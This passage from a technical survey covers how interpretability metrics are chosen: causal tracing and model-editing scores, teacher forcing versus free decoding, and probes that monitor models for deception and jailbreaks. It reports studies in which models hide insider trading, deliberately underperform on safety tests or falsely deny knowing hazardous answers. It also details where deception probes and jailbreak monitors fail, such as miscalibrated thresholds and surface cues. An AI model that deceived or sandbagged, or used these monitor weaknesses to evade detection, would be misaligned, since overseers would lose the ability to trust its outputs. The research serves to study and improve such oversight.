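These percentages should be interpreted carefully because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. ROME's success at layer 6, the layer that tracing suggested, is also not strong evidence for tracing, because most other layers did almost as well.

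Hase and colleagues also ran tests that left more room for tracing to help. They added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, which changed either one layer or five. They also tried four other goals:

- erasing a fact;
- strengthening a fact the model already knows;
- making the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised;
- making the model give the correct answer even though the subject is noised.

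Averaged across all combinations of method and goal, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the last goal, which copies the set-up of causal tracing but has little practical use. The main result also held for a second model, a second dataset, other measures of edit success and a different way of locating facts.

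These results all concern short factual completions in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The rewrite score is also a proxy, since it measures the probability of an answer the researchers supplied.

### Where a fact is carried and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures something different from what an editor needs to know, but they don't conclude that it is wrong. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, while an editor needs to find where a change would override that fact. Gradient-based attribution comes closer to measuring the latter, because it estimates the effect of a planned change.

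Tracing can correctly locate a fact even when edits at other layers also work. Suppose, as a simplification, that three layers add 0, 4 and 0 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris". Restoring layer 2 brings back the whole difference, so tracing correctly identifies layer 2 as the source. But an edit that adds −8 at any of the three layers changes the total to −4, and the model answers "Paris". Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit doesn't have to remove the old fact where it entered. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They also point out that real layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it is still surprising that edits work at so many layers.

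Tracing did help in choosing which token's activation to use. It drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average with the activation there than with those at other tokens.

### Random heads that work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit is evidence that the researcher found the right place in the model. It uses inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads with the most accurate truthfulness probes. The paper compares 16 such heads in Alpaca 7B with 16 random sets of 16 heads, a comparison missing from the original inference-time intervention experiment. With the usual difference-in-means vectors, steering the probe-chosen heads worked clearly better, and steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

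They then replaced those vectors with edits trained to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, acting only through the selected heads. With trained edits, the random sets of heads were often as good as the probe-chosen heads at making written answers truthful and informative, and both were about as good as training through every head. The first comparison had therefore tested the heads and the vectors together. A head with an inaccurate probe tends to yield a noisy difference in means, so the vector can fail even if the head would be a good place to intervene.

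Wang and Veitch next trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five worked as well as training through every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 did worse, so location mattered, but probe accuracy didn't predict which heads would work well. The probe-chosen heads had a slight advantage only in multiple-choice scores, so a researcher who judged by those scores could have concluded that the choice of heads still mattered.

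Whether probe accuracy helps in choosing where to intervene therefore depends on the intervention. It was useful for choosing heads when the vector was a simple difference in means, but not when training could find a better edit.

### Cases where location helped

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that choosing layers differently did improve edits. They distinguish the layers that look up a fact about a subject from the later components that turn it into an answer. Because causal tracing measures effects on the output, they expected it to tend to select the later components. An edit there might change the model's answer to one kind of prompt but leave it able to use the fact when answering other kinds.

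They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy in reading the sport rose rapidly, rather than the layer where it was highest, because a rise suggests that the layer is adding the information. For more varied facts, they found the components that directly affect the answer, then the feed-forward blocks that feed into those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen components and gave each selection method the same parameter budget.

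When Guo and colleagues edited models to change which sport they associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, beating edits at other locations by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained the edited models on the original answers for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old facts after edits to the lookup layers, but up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. Edits chosen by tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

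The advantage was smaller when the edits changed every athlete in one sport, and the retraining test was informative only for the task with 16 or 64 athletes. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis, so this isn't a quick metric that a researcher can apply to any behaviour. But the experiment shows that Hase and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every way of locating a fact or every test of an edit.

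In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to know exactly which weights store the knowledge to be removed. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. They then used unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge, to erase three of the groups. For email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that was given the weights assigned to those groups. But the size and direction of SimNPO's changes barely distinguished those weights from the others, with an AUROC of 0.515 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.915 for the informed method.

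The informed method's erasure also lasted better. After further training on other people's details, models edited with it leaked the fewest erased email addresses, although SimNPO was just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. This is evidence that locating the details accurately can make erasure more durable, but isn't necessary for good scores on the output. It isn't a fair test of causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the details at random across nearly all layers, so there was no single correct layer to find.

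Several other experiments found little benefit from localization. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the 800 components that seemed most important for a task. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but not substantially better than fine-tuning 800 random components. They argue that training moves a task to different components, so the components located before training are not a reliable guide to which ones matter afterwards.

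Chen and colleagues expected location to matter more for factual knowledge, because feed-forward blocks changed less during training than attention did. When they removed hazardous biology knowledge, the models got 73.6% of the test questions wrong with the located components, 71.6% with random ones and 68.5% with full fine-tuning. The located components beat random ones by 2 points, compared with 0.3 points when they removed a pattern-copying skill. Components located after a trial run of fine-tuning did better in an arithmetic test, but finding them requires training the model once before choosing what to train.

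Most of these experiments judge the edit by a supplied answer or a fixed set of options, which doesn't show whether the model will state the new fact in its own words.

### What the usual score leaves out

*The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), identifies four features of the usual score that make edits look better than they are:

- The test often reuses the prompt that the researcher used to make the edit.
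- The test uses teacher forcing.
- The test stops at the length of the correct answer.
- The score is the share of matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit.

Small error rates compound when the model generates each token from its own earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time when the earlier tokens are right. Its per-token teacher-forced score is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the time.

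The supplied tokens can also reveal the rest of the answer. After "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an unedited Llama 3 model. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6% of the dataset answer's tokens correctly when its own answer agreed with the dataset's and 37.6% when it disagreed, so the score barely reflected whether the model could produce the answer unaided.

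The usual score checks only as many tokens as the correct answer contains, so it ignores whatever the model writes next. It counts as correct two outputs that Yang and colleagues give as examples. In one, an edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. In the other, an edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

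### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct their wrong answers, applying each edit separately to the original model. In the realistic test, the prompt included an instruction, the model wrote an answer until it stopped naturally, and a second language model judged whether the answer was correct.

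Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat in this test, whereas the usual score was about 96% across models and datasets. The new questions explain little of the difference, since the average across models also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an established dataset of factual questions.

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one feature at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions. Their results form a sequence from the usual score to the realistic one:

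| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 | 0.805 |
| Let the model use its own earlier tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 | 0.613 |
| Judge the whole answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 | 0.545 |
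| Let the model stop by itself | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.344 |

The largest average falls came from ending teacher forcing (0.19) and letting the model decide when to stop (0.20). But the causes interact, so these shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had no fall when the model used its own tokens on the original prompt, but a fall of 0.14 when the prompt also had an instruction.

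Letting the model stop by itself may also make edits look worse than they are. Without the instruction, FT-M's score fell from 1.000 to 0.202 at this step, which suggests the edited model had learned the answer but not when to stop. That is a smaller problem than a missing fact for a user who can cut the text off after a few words.

### The ranking on Llama 2

An inflated score could still be useful for choosing a method if it inflated all of them about equally. It didn't. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat on QAEdit, with d as the difference between a method's two ranks:

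| Method | How it makes the edit | Usual score | Rank | Realistic score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes the model | 1.000 | 1 | 0.611 | 1 | 0 |
| WISE | Adds a second memory for edits | 0.998 | 2 | 0.216 | 5 | 9 |
| GRACE | Stores edits and retrieves them for similar prompts | 0.983 | 3 | 0.012 | 6 | 9 |
| ROME | Changes one feed-forward matrix | 0.955 | 4 | 0.585 | 2 | 4 |
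| MEND | Uses a trained network to predict the change | 0.942 | 5 | 0.333 | 4 | 1 |
| MEMIT | Changes several feed-forward matrices | 0.929 | 6 | 0.552 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 32) / (6 × 35) = 0.09

The usual score is therefore almost no help in ranking the methods. Sampling noise can't explain this, because each score comes from 12,715 questions. WISE really did have higher teacher-forced success than ROME (0.998 against 0.955), but it did much worse when the model had to write the answer. The same calculation gives −0.31 for Mistral 7B and −0.10 for Llama 3 8B, which had only five methods.

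FT-M, which had the highest usual score on all three models, did much better than the correlation suggests. It was the best method on Llama 2 in the realistic test, and because the unedited model had answered all these questions wrongly, its recovery is 100%. Assuming the unedited Mistral and Llama 3 also answered them all wrongly, recovery is almost 100% on Mistral and 81% on Llama 3.

But this success depended on FT-M being available. Without it, a researcher using Llama 2 would have chosen WISE, with a recovery of 37%. Methods can also tie at the maximum usual score, which leaves the choice between them to chance. With Mistral on CounterFact, a dataset of false replacement facts, FT-M and GRACE both had a perfect usual score, but FT-M scored 0.733 in the realistic test and GRACE scored 0.011.

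### A thousand edits in sequence

Someone who maintains a model may need to correct many facts, and later edits can damage earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another and then ran the realistic test. Success averaged 9.3% across methods and models. FT-M's rate was 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

FT-M's edits severely damaged the models' other knowledge. On unrelated questions, its realistic score was 0.072 for Llama 2, 0.204 for Mistral and 0.004 for Llama 3. GRACE left the unrelated answers intact but got no more than 2.2% of the edited questions right. A test of single edits couldn't have revealed either trade-off.

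The usual score showed the collapse of some methods but not others. ROME's score fell to 0.114 on Llama 2. WISE still scored 0.802, although the model edited with it answered only 19.5% of the questions correctly when generating its own answers.

### Free decoding as a core measure

Some newer work reports written answers alongside the teacher-forced score. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) uses free decoding, in which the model continues from its own tokens, as a main measure of whether an edit worked, carried over to rephrased questions and left other facts unchanged. It proposes GLIME, an editing method that trains on the new fact together with some earlier edits and general examples of good and bad answers. The table shows success on the edited prompts after a long sequence of edits from the MQuAKE dataset.

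| Model | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | GLIME, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free decoding | GLIME, free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.604 | 0.830 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.201 | 0.772 |

On Qwen, AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT, has the highest teacher-forced success, but GLIME succeeds nearly four times as often in free decoding. If the unedited model scores zero, recovery is 26%. The two measures still rank all seven methods similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, because the methods that collapsed score near the bottom on both. In Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 result, by contrast, the teacher-forced ranking was nearly uninformative but its top choice was right.

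Teacher forcing doesn't always give the higher score. On rephrased questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.497 on Llama with teacher forcing and 0.514 with free decoding. Jung and colleagues score these answers mainly by matching text, which can miss a correct answer worded differently, so they also check the results with a judge model.

Like AlphaEdit in these tests, GLIME edits a fixed group of early layers instead of tracing each fact. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters far more than where tracing locates a particular fact.

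### Scores for side effects

A good edit also leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Researchers usually check this by asking the edited model unrelated questions and comparing its answers with an answer key. They may count matching tokens under teacher forcing, or check that the model still prefers the true answer to the one the edit introduced. Liu and colleagues argue that these scores miss large changes because they don't compare the edited model with the original.

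They tested this with MEMIT, which chooses a change Δ to the weights W by minimising

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k_i − m_i‖² + λ Σ ‖Δk_j‖²

Here k_i is the activation for a fact to edit, and m_i is the output that would produce the new answer. The second sum penalises changes for other facts, whose activations are k_j, so a larger λ protects them more strongly. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once and varied λ by a factor of 10,000. They compared the usual scores with a simpler measure, the share of unrelated questions for which the edits left the model's most likely next token unchanged.

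| Protection, λ | CounterFact: prefers the true answer | CounterFact: same next token | ZsRE: teacher-forced accuracy | ZsRE: same next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

With the weakest protection, the most likely next token changed on about 70% of the ZsRE questions, yet teacher-forced accuracy was higher than before editing. A researcher choosing λ by that accuracy would prefer a setting that greatly changed the model's behaviour.

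The usual scores also ranked ten editing methods inconsistently on the two datasets. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.28 for exact answers and −0.09 for the scores in the table, compared with 0.97 for the new measure. The −0.09 exaggerates the problem, because it compares preference for the true answer on CounterFact with teacher-forced accuracy on ZsRE. The new measure could also rank the methods similarly on both datasets and still be wrong, so the 0.97 doesn't prove that it detects lost knowledge.

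A change in the next token may only be a change in style. After 2,000 edits with short answers, a chat model might start with the answer where it used to write a full sentence, and the new measure would count that as damage. The measure also covers only the start of the answer, so it would miss a false statement later in an answer that begins as before.

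## Choosing probes that are meant to detect behaviour

Developers also use probes to monitor models in use, flagging conversations in which the model may be lying or a user may be planning a cyberattack. Running a probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. Accuracy is the goal for a monitor, whereas for a probe used to pick a steering layer it is only a proxy for how well steering at that layer works. But developers can measure a monitor's accuracy only on labelled examples, which may differ from the conversations it will be run on.

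Developers usually train probes at several layers, with several training sets and architectures (ways of turning the activations at many tokens into one score). They keep the probe with the highest AUROC on validation data, then choose a threshold above which it raises a flag. A common method is to score a set of harmless conversations and pick the value that only a small share of the scores, such as 1%, exceed.

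### A probe trained on unfinished facts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a widely copied deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They placed each true statement after an instruction to be honest and again after one to be deceptive, leaving out its last five tokens so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the statement's words were the same in both cases, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's scores over the answer's tokens.

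In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 when the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. It also flagged some completely honest answers.

Validation data of the same kind would have been a poor basis for choosing the layer. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC was layer 4 of 80, probably because the instruction is easy to read from the activations at almost every layer. They instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate set of role-play scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had chosen their layer in a similar way.

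### Two thousand deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. (They compared only three layers: 20, 25 and 31.)

They then chose one probe using 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three datasets, and tested it on ten:

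| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best on the validation answers | 0.721 |
| Best for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The validated choice achieved 30% of the improvement available with hindsight. Hindsight is a hard standard to match, because it allowed a different probe for each dataset and each probe was scored on the same data used to choose it. But the advantage of matching probes to datasets was not due only to luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

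Seven of the ten datasets had no influence on the validated choice. On one of them, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 with the original instructions, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one scenario, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The probe flagged a truthful answer, perhaps because it had learned to detect departures from the assigned role.

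### Cues that accompany the label

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether earlier probes detect falsehood or something that usually accompanies it. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer yes/no questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can separate true answers from false ones from the prompt alone, so they also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

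Another test checked whether the probe was detecting truth or just instruction-following. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe passed if it rated "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

| Examples used to train the probe | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both after the character's prompt | AUROC, truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
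| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including some with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes depended partly on the prompt, and all four earlier probes in the table treated obedience as a sign of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, in the last row, on examples that separated truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the obedience test is unsurprising. Other cues probably still influence probes. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

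These tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say. A model playing a flat-earther on request isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, so the failures matter more for a detector of false statements than for one of deceptive intent. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists cues that could also mislead a probe for intent, including villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary and negative sentiment.

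Training probes on more kinds of example helps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on but about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

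Probes are worse at detecting kinds of lies that are missing from their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others. Training on all the datasets except the one being tested raised the average to 0.850.

Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer. They trained a second probe on the new kind of data and compared the two probes' weights, a and b, using the new data's covariance Σ:

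similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC on new kinds of data, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports over 93% across three models and 24 datasets. But training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new kind of data, which the developer could use to test the first probe directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for avoiding them.

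### A good AUROC with a bad threshold

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. Suppose scores for honest answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for deceptive answers follow the same curve with mean 2. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers. If new conversations are longer or cover other topics, all the scores might shift together:

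| Data | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| New, all scores 1 lower | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| New, all scores 1 higher | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |

Al Zami and colleagues found an extreme case in Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a set of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions usually scored Llama's lies in this dataset higher than its honest answers (AUROC 0.936). But all 139 lies scored below the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, so the probe caught none of them.

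Even the 0.936 came largely from wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the probe's AUROC was 0.779. About 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733 in that comparison, so the probe detected something besides the wording.

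Adjusting the threshold helps only if few honest answers have very high scores. When Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen to flag 1% of its honest answers, the same probe caught 32% of lies.

The labels in such benchmarks can also be wrong. Al Zami and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Activation-based detectors did much worse on new models whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues had checked, while a language model that read the reasoning text still did well.

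Monitors for harmful prompts have similar threshold problems. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four models to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 12% to 26% of the harmless prompts in two collections from real users. Each threshold came from only 200 prompts, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The probes' harmless training examples had also included prompts from Dolly, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts.

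Setting the threshold on real users' prompts cut false alarms to about 5% or less, but average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. With false alarms limited to 1%, average detection was 19–42%, even though the average AUROC was 0.88–0.95. The averages also include complete failures. For one kind of jailbreak on one model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.885 but caught none of the prompts at the 5% limit.

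A default threshold can be just as unsuitable. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5 worked best for a classifier of malicious prompts on unfamiliar datasets.

### When the behaviour is rare

Validation sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but in use the behaviour may be rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 5% of honest ones. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

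share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

On a balanced validation set, 95% of the same probe's flags would be correct. The difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which is 95% in both cases.

At least half of the flags will be correct only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.96%. At 26%, the top of the range that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on real users' prompts, fewer than 4% of flags would be correct. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms, but the probe then misses more lies. With 1% false alarms and 32% sensitivity, as in Al Zami and colleagues' test, 24% of flags would be correct and the probe would miss about two-thirds of the lies.

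### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each probe architecture from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks because attacks are rare, and set each threshold to minimise the same loss.

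The validation data contained only short prompts. The test data included long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens for ordinary traffic.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention (learns how much weight to give each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
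| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Sum of the highest token scores, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The probe architectures missed similar shares of short attacks but performed very differently on long prompts. Averaging token scores dilutes the signal, because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. Taking the highest token score avoids this but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a high score. Attention within short windows is a compromise between the two. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

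Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss reduced the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with the median seed. Switching from the linear probe to the best architecture reduced the error by 3.9 points. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, so the validation data were only a rough guide to which seed would perform well under the changes.

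Kramár and colleagues selected the short-window probe after seeing the test results, and rejected a version with a slightly lower error because its result was less certain. The selected probe's 2.6% error is therefore not a fully independent estimate. Selecting it this way can't explain its advantage over the linear probe, which held in every resampled comparison. The researchers also sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars.

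### Separate layers for detection and steering

In the October 2026 study *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio used probes to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they chose the earliest layer where a difference-in-means probe had its highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. This was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations.

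They then compared five probes at each chosen layer. The table shows how well the probe with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from the training source performed on data from other sources. For deception, three probes tied for the highest AUROC.

| Behaviour | AUROC, same source | AUROC, changed data | Caught at 1% false alarms, same source | Caught at 1% false alarms, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
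| Deception (role-play scenarios) | 1.000 | 0.654 to 0.706 | Too few examples | 2% to 8% |
| High stakes (real conversations) | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94% | 7% |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | 0.976 | 0.879 | 86% | 20% |

Choosing by the same-source score worked fairly well. On the changed data, the chosen probe was the best of the five for sycophancy and within 0.02 AUROC of the best for high stakes. But the score greatly overstated how well the chosen probe would do. For deception, the score couldn't distinguish between the leading probes. Choosing a layer was almost as hard, since layers 11 to 20 all had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996.

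For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used a different metric. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present. With D as the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", the effect of steering is

(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_with comes from transcripts that do show the behaviour. The five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, each steered alone at strength 1, were 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two.

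On held-out data, steering with the difference in means at strength 2 had an effect of 1.53 for deception on the training source, but only 0.35 on the role-play scenarios. For high stakes, the effect was 1.34 on real conversations. For sycophancy, steering all five chosen layers at strength 1 had an effect of −0.53 on the training source and −0.92 on arithmetic, the opposite of what the single-layer effects suggested.

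The metric also predicted written answers poorly. For high stakes on real conversations, a judge's rating of the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10, while coherence fell from 6.2 to 3.9. For sycophancy on arithmetic, the rating rose from about 1 to 9.4 at strength 1, where the metric was strongly negative, though coherence was only 4.2. Each rating is the judge's average score over 24 answers, and nobody had checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

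Bajwa and Poesio used the difference in means to choose the layers for both detection and steering, then compared it with logistic regression at those layers, which they call "a mild bias toward it on both sides of the comparison". Logistic regression still detected deception and high stakes best on changed data, and the bias against it makes that result more convincing. The difference in means was better at steering the same two behaviours, but that result is less certain because logistic regression might have worked better at other layers. The held-out tests covered only the chosen layers, so they don't show how much was gained by choosing separate layers for detection and steering.

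## What choosing the best of many candidates does to the result

A candidate that ranks first on a metric can perform worse than its score suggests for two reasons. The metric may measure the wrong thing, as when a vector scores well in multiple choice but doesn't change written answers. Or the metric may be sound but computed on too few prompts, so the candidate ranked first partly by luck. Testing on more prompts reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't make a multiple-choice score a better predictor of written answers.

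### How much a weak proxy can find

Suppose that, across candidates, the proxy score and the true effect follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that true effects have a standard deviation of σ. A candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected true effect ρz standard deviations above average. If a researcher picks the highest of n proxy scores, z is on average the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, written κ_n. The expected true effect of the pick, compared with the average candidate, is therefore

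ρ σ κ_n

The table gives this in units of σ.

| Candidates, n | κ_n | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

A perfect proxy would achieve an expected gain of κ_n over an average candidate, so ρ is the share of that gain a proxy achieves on average. With ten candidates, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 helps as much as testing 100 candidates with ρ still at 0.3. The pick can still be worse than the average candidate. With 100 candidates, this happens about 22% of the time when ρ = 0.3 and almost never when ρ = 0.9.

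The formula assumes the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring layers and strengths are not independent, so 110 settings behave like a smaller number of independent candidates. The relevant ρ is computed across the competing candidates, such as the layers for one behaviour, rather than pooled over many behaviours. The gain is measured relative to the average candidate, so if most candidates do harm, the chosen one may still be worse than no intervention.

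### When the correlation fails at the top

The normality assumption matters because choosing the best candidate uses only the top of the distribution, where a proxy can behave differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is a discrepancy independent of it. They show that the result of selecting harder depends on how often ξ takes extreme values:

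- If G and ξ are both normal, the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero, but very slowly.
- If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, G stops improving beyond some proxy score.
- If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

When errors have thick tails, an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error. As a rough guide for this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the true goal. Even with a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half of them, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

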